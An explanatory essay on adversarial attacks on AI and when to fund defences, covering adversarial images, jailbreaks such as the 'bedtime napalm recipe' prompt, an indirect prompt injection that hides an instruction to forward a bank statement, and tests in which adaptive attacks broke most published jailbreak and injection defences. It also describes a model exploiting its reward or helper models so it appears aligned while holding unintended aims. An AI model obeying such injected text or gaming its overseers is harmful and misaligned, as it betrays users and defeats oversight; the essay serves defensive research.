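# Adversarial attacks on AI: present or future threat, and what the timing means for research priorities

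## What an attack on an AI system is, and what "present threat" can mean

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make it fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The input might be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a spam email with odd spellings, or a paragraph that gets a chatbot to write something its developer trained it to refuse. The study of such attacks, called adversarial machine learning, is about two decades old and very large. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to mid-2024.

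People who work on these attacks disagree about whether criminals already use them to any real extent, and so whether defences deserve effort now or can wait. They disagree partly about the evidence, but probably a good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "threat", which can cover anything from an attack shown only in a laboratory to one that has taken money from someone's account.

### The cat and the guacamole

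An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong output. The field's stock example is a photograph of a tabby cat, which Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image classifier (a program that assigns a label to a picture) labels the photograph "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After somebody alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the same classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

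Finding the alteration takes no insight into cats. It relies on the network's loss, which Carlini (2018), in *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, defines as a measure of how wrong the network is on an input for a given label. A photograph of a dog has a small loss for "dog" and a large one for "guacamole". During training, a program repeatedly works out how to nudge the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the loss on the training pictures falls. The mathematical tool for this is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. An attacker uses the same tool but leaves the parameters alone and nudges the pixels, so that the loss rises. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change d that will

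> maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

where x is the original picture written as a long list of numbers, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and ‖d‖ is the size of the change, which may not exceed a small limit e. Researchers most often measure the size by the largest change to any single number in the list. An attacker who insists on guacamole, and would not settle for "dog", picks guacamole as a target label t and makes L(x + d, t) as small as possible under the same limit.

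Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* works through the cat example in full. The picture is 299 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker has 268,203 numbers to adjust. Athalye sets e at 2/255, so no colour value changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. The program takes a step along the gradient, moves any value that is past the limit back to it, and repeats. After 10 steps the loss for "guacamole" is 4.19, a probability of about 1.5%. After 20 steps the probability is about 56%, and after 100 it is over 99%.

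Rotating the picture a little changes the label back to "tabby cat". Labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) describes an attempt to overcome this limitation by searching for changes that would survive rotation, zoom and blur. The attempt produced a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, labelled a rifle from every viewpoint.

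The limit e is more a convenience for scoring classifiers than a fact about attackers, and this causes a lot of confusion. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", explained that if the change is small enough, the altered picture certainly still shows a cat, so researchers can score the classifier without paying someone to look at every image. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) preferred a definition that covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", however large the change, and called the small-change version "not a current, applied security problem". Carlini was blunter in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, saying "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole." Carlini's reason for showing the picture was that the same weakness affects all machine-learning models, including those that people have a motive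 to fool.

### Who attacks whom

Spam filters are the oldest such case. A spammer misspells the words that give an advertisement away, or pads it with words common in ordinary messages, and the filter lets it through. This is evasion, which here means getting harmful content past a classifier that is in use. Academics often use the word more broadly, for any adversarial example that an attacker presents after training, including the cat. The spammer is an outsider, and the attack harms the people who run the filter or rely on it.

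In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. Carlini's example is a user who asks for the recipe for napalm, saying that their mother used to read it to them at bedtime. The user is attacking the developer's safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse, including refusal training, output filters and account bans. Any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. Vassilev and colleagues list misuse as a separate goal for attacks on generative systems, with no counterpart in their scheme for older classifiers.

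In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger's message includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of words, and may act on both. The harm depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot that only writes summaries will produce a strange summary, but an AI agent, which can use tools to browse, send email or run code, may send the statement.

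Jailbreaking is also the easier attack to practise, because a jailbreaker sees every answer and can try again immediately. Someone who plants text in a web page usually has to guess which assistant will read it, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

### Threat models

Whether a system is secure depends on what the attacker can do, so security researchers begin by writing down their assumptions about the attacker, which form a threat model. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

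The spammer's goal is to get an advertisement into inboxes while the filter otherwise works as usual. A different attacker might want to make the filter useless to everyone, or to extract private information from it. The spammer's capability is limited to rewriting the email, which must stay readable for the advertisement to work. The spammer cannot change the data that trained the filter (doing so is called "poisoning" and is a separate subject). Malware writers face a tighter constraint, since the altered program must still run. Strategy is how the attacker constructs an input within these limits, for instance by first changing the words the filter weights most heavily.

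Attackers differ most in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly, as in the cat example. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do this. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, as any customer can. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker has some knowledge, since someone trying to fool a malware detector knows that it detects malware and must have some idea of which features it examines.

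A black-box attacker, who lacks the target model's gradient, can train a substitute model and attack that instead. The resulting adversarial examples often transfer to the real target. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four networks together were shown to a fifth that the attack had not used. Each network took a turn as the fifth, and none classified more than 6% of the images correctly in that role.

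A laboratory success rate means little without knowing the threat model behind it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. A white-box result shows how badly a model could fail, but criminals attacking a closed product may be much less successful.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. Goodfellow observed that when the attacker does, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. But once a product is on sale, the defender has already moved, so attackers can study its defences and design an adaptive attack, one that takes those defences into account. Goodfellow thought this was the main reason adversarial robustness (how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail) was still an unsolved problem in 2018.

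### Five claims inside "present threat"

Someone who calls adversarial attacks a present threat may be making any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The weakness exists: some input makes the model fail.
2. Researchers can exploit it in a deployed product, with whatever filters and permissions surround the model there.
3. Attackers try to exploit it.
4. Attackers succeed.
5. The harm is serious.

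The cat shows only that the weakness exists. Strictly speaking, the same is true of the turtle, because Inception v3 is a network and not a product. Labsix nevertheless concluded from the turtle that earlier work had badly underestimated the danger to systems in use. The turtle did remove one reason for thinking that the weakness could never matter outside a computer.

Experiments can show, at most, that an attack works on a deployed product. Learning whether attackers try it requires evidence from real use, such as server logs, captured emails or live web pages. A lack of recorded attacks is hard to interpret, since it may mean that nobody attacked or that nobody was looking.

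Ordinary software security has long made similar distinctions. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*, a security firm's guide to the standard scoring system for software flaws, lists three grades of exploit maturity: nobody has reported an exploit, somebody has shown a proof of concept, or attackers have used one. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, now uses similar grades in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a new field with the values "feasible" (works in a research setting), "demonstrated" (works in an exercise on a realistic system) and "realized" (a hostile party has used it in a real incident). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these values. The three values correspond roughly to the first four claims, because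 "realized" covers both attempts and successes.

None of these grades measures harm. The software scoring system rates impact separately, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise define risk by both the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome. Either can be high while the other is low. Some spam gets past filters every day, but most recipients can delete it with a keystroke. An injected instruction to an agent with access to a company's bank account could lose the company a lot of money the first time it works, even if nobody has tried it yet. The last claim therefore depends partly on what people have connected the model to.

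Even careful authors can treat a demonstration as a real-world attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) praises ATLAS for its "real-world case studies" and gives two examples: the hijacking of a financial transaction through a company's AI assistant, and Morris II, a prompt that copies itself from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. Security researchers staged both attacks. These cases are good evidence that such attacks can work, but they are no evidence that criminals use them.

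### From spam filters to agents

Spammers were disguising their messages to get past filters by the early 2000s, before researchers had formally analysed the problem. Dalvi and colleagues did so in 2004, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work, which showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could fool a linear filter, which adds up a score for each word, while leaving the message readable.

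In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients could do the same to more complex models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the date is that of the online copy, and the paper came out in 2013) came from security research. Earlier in 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear version succeeded on 0.025% of files, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. They then joined Biggio's group, whose gradient-based attack evaded such detectors easily. The group's formula is close to the standard one. It searches within a maximum distance of the original file for the version that the classifier is most confident is harmless, because a file that only just passed could easily be stopped by moving the classifier's threshold.

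Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks learn, and had no attacker in mind. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every picture they tried. By Biggio and Roli's account, the team expected the object or its background to change visibly, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible. In their tests on handwritten digits, images made to fool one classifier also fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. The paper named these images "adversarial examples", and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a fast way of making them. Thousands of papers on image classifiers followed. The field's best-known attack was therefore one that nobody had a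 reason to carry out, although the less famous work on spam and malware had dealt with real opponents from the start.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could attempt a jailbreak without using any mathematics. Agents came into wider use from 2025, and in September of that year MITRE added agent techniques to its ATLAS catalogue, including planting false entries in an agent's memory and stealing data through the tools it can call. The catalogue then held 33 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter reported that by May 2026 their project had contributed to more than 20 new case studies and MITRE had begun updating the catalogue every month.

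## Arguments for starting before attackers do, and for waiting

A person can want more research on adversarial examples without believing that any criminal uses them. In 2019 Catherine Olsson, a machine-learning researcher, distinguished unsolved research problems from real-world threat models. The guacamole cat, a cat photo altered so that a classifier labels it guacamole, is an unsolved research problem because nobody knows how to build an image classifier that small changes cannot fool, but it is a poor threat model. Olsson thought that machine-learning experts usually knew the difference and that people in the media and policy often missed it.

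This matters for timing because an unrealistic assumption does much more harm in a threat model than in a research problem. Researchers can learn from a heavily simplified problem, but a company wastes its money if it buys protection against an attack that no one has reason to attempt. A paper confuses the two when it uses car crashes as its motivation and then studies changes too small to see.

### The case for an early start

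Defences take a long time to find. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini looks back on some nine thousand papers about adversarial examples and sees "very limited progress" on a task that any five-year-old can do. A company that starts looking for a defence on the day of the first attack will probably be exposed for years. But slow progress is also a reason to doubt that the work will succeed. Carlini advised AI safety researchers to pick problems that do not require solving this one, because otherwise "you're going to lose". Slow progress therefore supports an early start only if the problem can be solved, or if a partial defence is worth having.

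Early design decisions are also hard to undo. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that developers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early on. The paper also cites the Internet, whose designers intended it as an academic tool and gave no thought to security. Engineers have been patching it for decades. The 75% figure comes from conventional engineering and may not apply to AI models, which developers replace often. It probably applies better to the systems built around them. For example, if an assistant receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of words, replacing the model does not change that.

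Researchers can work more carefully when they are not responding to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that expert review is not enough and that solutions must also be "age tested". They cite Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the flaw. Flaws in defences against adversarial examples have also been found after publication, but sooner. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 published defences that Carlini and others had shown to be weaker than first reported. Such testing needs outsiders with full details and plenty of time, and a company under attack is unlikely to provide either.

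Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies will pay for defences once they need them, because competitors race to be first to market and regulators tend to act after a disaster. They cite Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and 346 people died in two crashes. They add that regulators can ask for more when researchers already have a solution.

Researchers can do much of this work without building anything dangerous, because a harmless example is enough to disprove a guarantee. Suppose a developer promises that no change smaller than e will alter a classifier's label. The promise covers every picture, so it is false if even one such change switches a picture's label from "cat" to "guacamole". That example doesn't show that the guarantee matters in practice, though, and a car that stops safely when a road sign is missing may not need it. Carlini (2021) argues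 both sides in a set of slides. One line reads "I don't care if a defense is robust", and Carlini explains that what counts is learning something new. In the same slides, Carlini urges colleagues to work on real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, under realistic threat models.

The weakness can also do harm before anyone exploits it, because it keeps people from using the technology. An article from the University of Edinburgh quotes Carlini's view that developers won't be able to deploy models as widely as they would like "if it's trivial to make them do bad things". On this view, a low number of attacks could partly reflect caution. For example, a bank that keeps its assistant away from customers' accounts prevents thefts through the assistant, but customers can't use it to pay bills.

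### The worst case without an attacker

Carlini's slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) list three kinds of robustness that researchers might want to improve: general robustness, robustness against the worst-case attack, and robustness against practical attacks. Only the last needs real attackers. The argument for the other two is that an adversary gives an estimate of the true worst case. If someone trying to make a model fail cannot do it, chance won't either.

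Let S be the set of inputs that an attacker may try, and L(x) the model's loss on input x. The attacker looks for the largest value of L(x) in S. An input in S that turns up by accident cannot have a larger loss than that maximum. So if a thorough attacker finds no input in S with a high loss, no accidental input in S will have one either.

The conclusion depends on the attacker being thorough. With image classifiers, where gradients guide the search, Carlini claimed he could tell within two days whether a defence works, but he thought nobody in the world could do this for a language model. The conclusion also depends on S, the set of changes the attacker may make. An attack that can change each colour value by at most 2 does not test how the model handles the same street in fog.

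A successful attack is also weak evidence of how often a model will fail by accident. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs wrong. That accident rate would be excellent for many purposes, and someone who faces no attackers could reasonably do no further work on the model's errors.

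Goodfellow has also suggested uses for this research outside security. By 2018, a training method that grew out of adversarial examples had performed best in a thorough comparison of ways to learn from partly labelled data. Adversarial examples can also expose a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Goodfellow compares the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. These uses are good reasons for somebody to do the research, but they do not make it urgent.

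### When one model trains another

Ordinary training can also search for the worst case, which makes it urgent again even if no criminal is looking for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. A program then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. This is much like the attack on the cat classifier, because the program searches for text that produces a high score. The search can lead to text that deserves the score or text that merely fools the reward model, depending on which is easier to find.

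FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for making advanced AI safe use "helper" models to train or check a main model. All current models have exploitable weaknesses, so the helpers will have them too, and a main model that exploits those weaknesses may finish training with the wrong aims while appearing to have the right ones. FAR.AI notes that reward models already give high scores to gibberish, which is why developers penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour.

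The danger depends on what the main model can do to the helper and what it gains by doing it. FAR.AI, which calls its ratings subjective, rated the risk high where the helper's score is the training target. It rated the risk low to medium where the main model learns by imitating examples, because the model then gains nothing by fooling the helper. It gave the same rating where the helper only inspects the main model, unless the developer keeps adjusting the training until the inspection finds no problems.

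FAR.AI itself raises a decent objection, which is that a flaw a model can exploit need not be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car's reward model might give 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs, and minus 10 for crashing. Anyone with stickers could make the car circle, but nobody could make it crash. Helpers may be good enough if all their mistakes are like the circling. FAR.AI worries mainly about mistakes that leave a capable model with aims its developers did not intend.

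FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI on which a large part of the world economy depends), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. If these estimates are about right, waiting is a bad plan, because developers will need the helpers before a solution is likely to exist. But the estimates also make robustness research look less promising. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about designing safety methods that work even when the helpers have flaws, for instance by using several unrelated checks or by keeping the main model from querying the tools that will inspect it.

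Robustness has looked a little more tractable since then. In 2023 FAR.AI knew of no system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, posting as gleave.me (2025), later wrote that language models with the best defences "can be difficult even for experts to exploit", although developers often weaken those defences to keep a product fast. This progress is against outsiders who attack through prompts, and it may not help much against a training program that can query a reward model millions of times.

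### Studying the wrong game

The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows yet what the attackers will do, so early researchers may spend years on the wrong problem, as they have before. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, found well over fifty papers on defences that all used much the same rules as the guacamole example, in which the attacker makes small changes to a randomly chosen picture. They knew of no applied work that had combined these rules with a proper threat model to secure a real system.

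Their scheme for describing an attack covers the attacker's goal and knowledge, as Biggio and Roli's does, and also who moves first and whether the game repeats. The most useful part sorts attacks by the inputs that the attacker may submit, in five cases:

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
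| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that gets past both face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a particular content | A spammer delivers an advertisement, or a malware author a program that still runs |
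| Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row is closest to what the fifty-odd papers studied. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and could not find one. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, but if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one. Viewers of the pirated boxing match, for example, don't mind the cropping.

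They then asked what a real attacker would do in the scenarios that papers used as motivation. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can buy a clear spray for the licence plate. A cheque forger gains little from fooling the bank's handwriting reader, because a teller who looks at the cheque will reverse the payment. In each case the attacker had an easier method that a robust classifier would not stop.

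Some of the defences could make things worse. An attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences made this attack easier because they raised the error rate on unaltered inputs.

They also ran a small experiment on the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they kept each digit legible and changed only the background, with no limit on how much, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also caused the classifier to make mistakes, with a median of six tries before the first one.

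Goodfellow helped set up the small-change game in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that whatever solved it would also work on harder problems. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing. The best defences came from training directly on the game's score, and they did not work against attacks outside the game's limits.

All this shows that early work can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence for waiting, because spammers, malware authors and pirates were already active when those fifty papers came out, and the researchers could have studied them. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to stay forward-looking but lean towards real situations. They praised a study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words and built a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter was far from perfect, but it addressed a tactic that attackers were using at the time.

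That reply doesn't help with products that don't exist yet. In 2018 nobody could have copied the rules of the game from an AI agent that reads its owner's email. Researchers who wanted to start early had to guess. The image work that carried over to chatbots was mostly attack techniques. Carlini describes an adapted version of the cat method that searches for characters to add to a forbidden request so that the chatbot begins its answer by agreeing to help.

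Researchers can also hedge by spreading their work across different problems. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against concentrating on any one simplification, and suggest studying visible changes, attacks that the defender did not foresee, and attackers with limited access. In 2018, Goodfellow similarly recommended studying new attack models, messy real problems as well as toy ones, and areas other than vision.

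A year later Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, chose an attacker whose behaviour is easier to predict. Whatever the product is, someone who finds an input that works will use it again. Suppose a classifier gets a share r of ordinary inputs wrong and the attacker can submit m inputs. Finding the first mistake takes about 1/r tries, and the attacker repeats it for the rest, so the share of errors becomes

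> (m − 1/r) / m

If a classifier has an error rate of 2% and an attacker submits 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error and can repeat it for the other 9,950, so the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. Keeping that figure down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended reducing ordinary errors, but their co-author Goodfellow argued that this would not stop such an attacker.

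Goodfellow suggested a model that keeps changing after release. The simplest version remembers every input and declines to classify one it has seen before. This would be hopeless as a product, because it would refuse the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people, and a spammer could evade it by slightly varying the message. But it beats any fixed model against this attack, and a researcher could discover that without knowing what future attackers will want.

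### Money, publicity and cheaper research later

Researchers who work on robustness could work on other problems instead. FAR.AI judged in 2023 that the field was already crowded and had made only modest progress, and advised researchers to be selective. It saw more room for useful work on realistic threat models and on systems that resemble future AI, such as large language models. How much an extra researcher contributes may therefore depend heavily on which part of the field they work in.

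Defences can also make a model perform worse when it is not under attack. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image classifier and one with a defence called adversarial logit pairing. The defended model did better under attack and worse otherwise, so it was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. A company that expects fewer should leave the defence switched off. Research can still start early, because a company can keep a finished defence in reserve if it can install it quickly when needed.

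Publishing attacks before anyone uses them may also teach attackers. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that attack code had already spread widely while defences were "struggling to keep up". The usual reply from software security is that publication gets flaws fixed, but this works less well for machine learning because there may be no fix. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a short patch cannot make a machine-learning model free of errors.

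Another CSET report, *Securing AI*, gives a better reply: users need working attacks to find out whether they are at risk. A company can often tell that it runs a flawed version of ordinary software without attacking it, but machine-learning systems are more often tailored to their users, so trying an attack may be the only way to know. CSET adds that published attacks tend to ignore practical obstacles such as lighting, noise and getting access, which limits their value to criminals too. If attacks must be published at some point, it is safer to publish them while real attacks are rare, because defenders then have a chance to act first. We would need evidence to know whether real attackers read the papers.

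The last reason to wait is that AI will make the research cheaper. FAR.AI expects far more money to go into robustness once large parts of the economy depend on AI systems, and it expects automated research to make defences cheaper to find. It also expects attackers to have more to gain and to use the same tools, so cheaper research alone favours neither side. Defenders would benefit more if some defences are hard to find but almost impossible to break once found. FAR.AI cites cryptography as a precedent. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, and the US encryption standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor from 2001 has not been broken. Nobody knows whether machine learning has an equivalent. And if FAR.AI is right about helper models, developers will be relying on exploitable ones while they build the AI that is meant to do the research.

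### The lead-time inequality

Cryptographers have a simple rule for deciding when to prepare for an attack that nobody can carry out yet. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects online payments, and replacing that encryption takes years. In *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (2015), Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Waterloo, defines x as the number of years information must stay secret, y as the years needed to replace the encryption, and z as the years until the computer exists. The information is safe only if x + y is less than z. If it must stay secret for 5 years and the computer is 15 years away, replacing the encryption has to take less than 10 years.

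The x is there because a spy can record an encrypted message today and read it when the computer arrives. Most attacks on AI systems don't reach back in this way, since a jailbreak found in 2030 does nothing to a conversation held in 2026. (A model with public weights is a partial exception, because its developer can't recall it.) For most purposes, then, x drops out. But Mosca's y assumes that a replacement more or less exists, and for adversarial attacks somebody still has to find one. Let D be the years needed to find a defence, R the years needed to put it into use, and T the years until attackers arrive. Work must start now if

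> D + R > T

If D + R is smaller than T, the work can wait for T − D − R years. If it is larger, even starting immediately leaves D + R − T years without protection. Attackers began targeting spam filters decades ago, so T is zero for them and the rule allows no delay, whatever the values of D and R.

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals will begin to attack some new kind of AI agent in 10 years, that finding a defence takes 6 years, and that installing it takes 2. Then D + R is 8 years, and researchers can work on something else for two years and still have the defence installed when the attacks begin.

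But nobody knows T that precisely. The table assumes a 25% chance that attackers arrive in year 4, a 50% chance of year 10, and a 25% chance of year 16, which keeps the average at 10 years. It shows the years without protection in each case and the average weighted by these probabilities.

| Start of work | Defence in use | Attackers in year 4 | Year 10 | Year 16 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
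| Now | Year 8 | 4 years | 0 | 0 | 1 year |
| In 2 years | Year 10 | 6 years | 0 | 0 | 1.5 years |
| In 4 years | Year 12 | 8 years | 2 years | 0 | 3 years |

The two-year wait that seemed to add no exposure now adds half a year of it on average. If attackers arrive early, they do damage that a late arrival would not make up for, so uncertainty about the arrival time T favours starting sooner.

Cryptographers also deal with uncertainty by planning for several possible dates. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a method for assessing the risk to company networks, considers quantum computers arriving in 5, 10 and 15 years and calls these "planning scenarios rather than predictions". *Quantum Horizon* (2026) tries many start and arrival dates for the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. A switch to quantum-resistant cryptography that starts in 2026 finishes by about 2031, well before a quantum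 computer arriving in 2035, which the paper treats as an early date. Among the cases tried, the switch finished too late only when it started around 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early. About a decade before, Mosca, in *Quantum Computing*, had put the chance of encryption being broken at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031, and a plan based on a single date would have needed several revisions.

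Uncertainty about the right problem works in favour of waiting. Go back to the invented agent, and suppose that researchers who start now have a chance p of choosing the right problem, while in two years' time the right problem will be obvious. If they guess wrong, they notice in year 2 and start again, and finish no sooner than if they had waited. So an immediate start saves half a year of exposure with probability p, and wastes two years of research otherwise. Write h for the harm done in one unprotected year and c for the cost of a year's research. Starting now is worth it when 0.5 × p × h is greater than 2 × (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

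> h / c > 4 × (1 − p) / p

If the guess is as likely to be right as wrong, starting early is worthwhile only if an unprotected year does more than 4 times as much harm as a year of research costs. If the guess has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the harm must be more than 36 times the cost. Harm from an unprotected agent with access to bank accounts could easily exceed even the higher threshold, while harm from a program that labels holiday photographs is unlikely to reach either.

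This assumes researchers notice their mistake promptly. Suppose they carry on with the wrong problem until year 4. Their defence then comes into use in year 12, and the average gap is 3 years. If their guess had an even chance of being right, the overall average is 2 years, compared with 1.5 for those who waited. An early start can therefore be worse than a late one, even ignoring the cost. The small-change game illustrates the risk, because its clear rules and easy scoring kept people publishing on it for years.

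Faster research reduces the value of a head start but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research from year 2 onwards. Researchers who wait until then need 3 years instead of 6, so they finish in year 5 and have a defence in use in year 7. Those who start now have 4 years' worth of work left in year 2, finish it in year 4, and have a defence in use in year 6. Their lead is one year instead of two. If the same AI also brings attacks forward to year 6, only those who start now will have a defence in time.

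Reducing R is the safest choice, because it helps whatever the attack turns out to be. Mosca advises organisations to keep switching costs low and to design systems so that cryptographic tools can be replaced quickly, partly to prepare for unforeseen threats. In the example, cutting R from two years to one shortens the average gap by three months, whether researchers start now or wait two years.

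## Laboratory experiments: how long defences take to find

When to start work on a defence depends heavily on D, the number of years it takes to find one. Nobody can know D in advance for a new kind of attack, but researchers have spent more than a decade proposing defences and breaking each other's, and their record gives some idea of it. They can usually stop a particular attack fairly quickly. They have had much less success finding defences that still work after the attacker changes tactics, and ten years was not enough to find one for image classifiers.

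### Ten years of image classifiers

Image classifiers should have been an easy place to start building defences, because a defender can find a classifier's mistakes automatically by following the gradient, just as an attacker can. Ordinary software has no gradient to follow, so people have to find its bugs one at a time.

Carlini's 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* reviews how the field used this advantage. It includes a demonstration on a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The defended classifier labelled 92% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under the designers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the sample used, although an attack should lower it. The defence had looked good only because that attack didn't work. When Carlini changed one character in the attack's code and left the defence alone, accuracy fell to 5%.

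Weak papers are easy to pick out, so Carlini also looked at the best ones. In 2020 researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for scoring defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The best score under attack had been rising in a roughly straight line until then, and Carlini was fairly optimistic. Extending the line would have given about 90% by 2024, but the scores levelled off.

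Progress continued on ImageNet, a larger collection of pictures. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, describe a 2024 result that beat earlier work by more than 10 percentage points. It came from training a model with a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model classified 83.9% of pictures correctly without an attack and 71% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. Spending more on training can therefore provide some robustness against an attacker limited to very small changes.

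### Why the tester has to know the defence

In an adaptive attack on a machine learning system, the attacker is assumed to know how the defence works, just as cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system. A test without adaptive attacks mostly measures how much the defence's designers knew about old attacks.

Two re-evaluations of defences for image classifiers support this point. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner attacked nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, each under the conditions its designers had specified. Six failed completely and a seventh failed partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues got past all thirteen of the newer defences they chose, even though the designers had generally tried to run adaptive attacks themselves.

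In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks got through.

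| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully tuned instruction against harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
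| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Has a separate program flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Has a separate program flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a dummy request and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also overstate what an ordinary criminal could do. The attacker could keep trying, and often saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product might not reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be beaten at all, and left the question of how much effort that takes for later work. They accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

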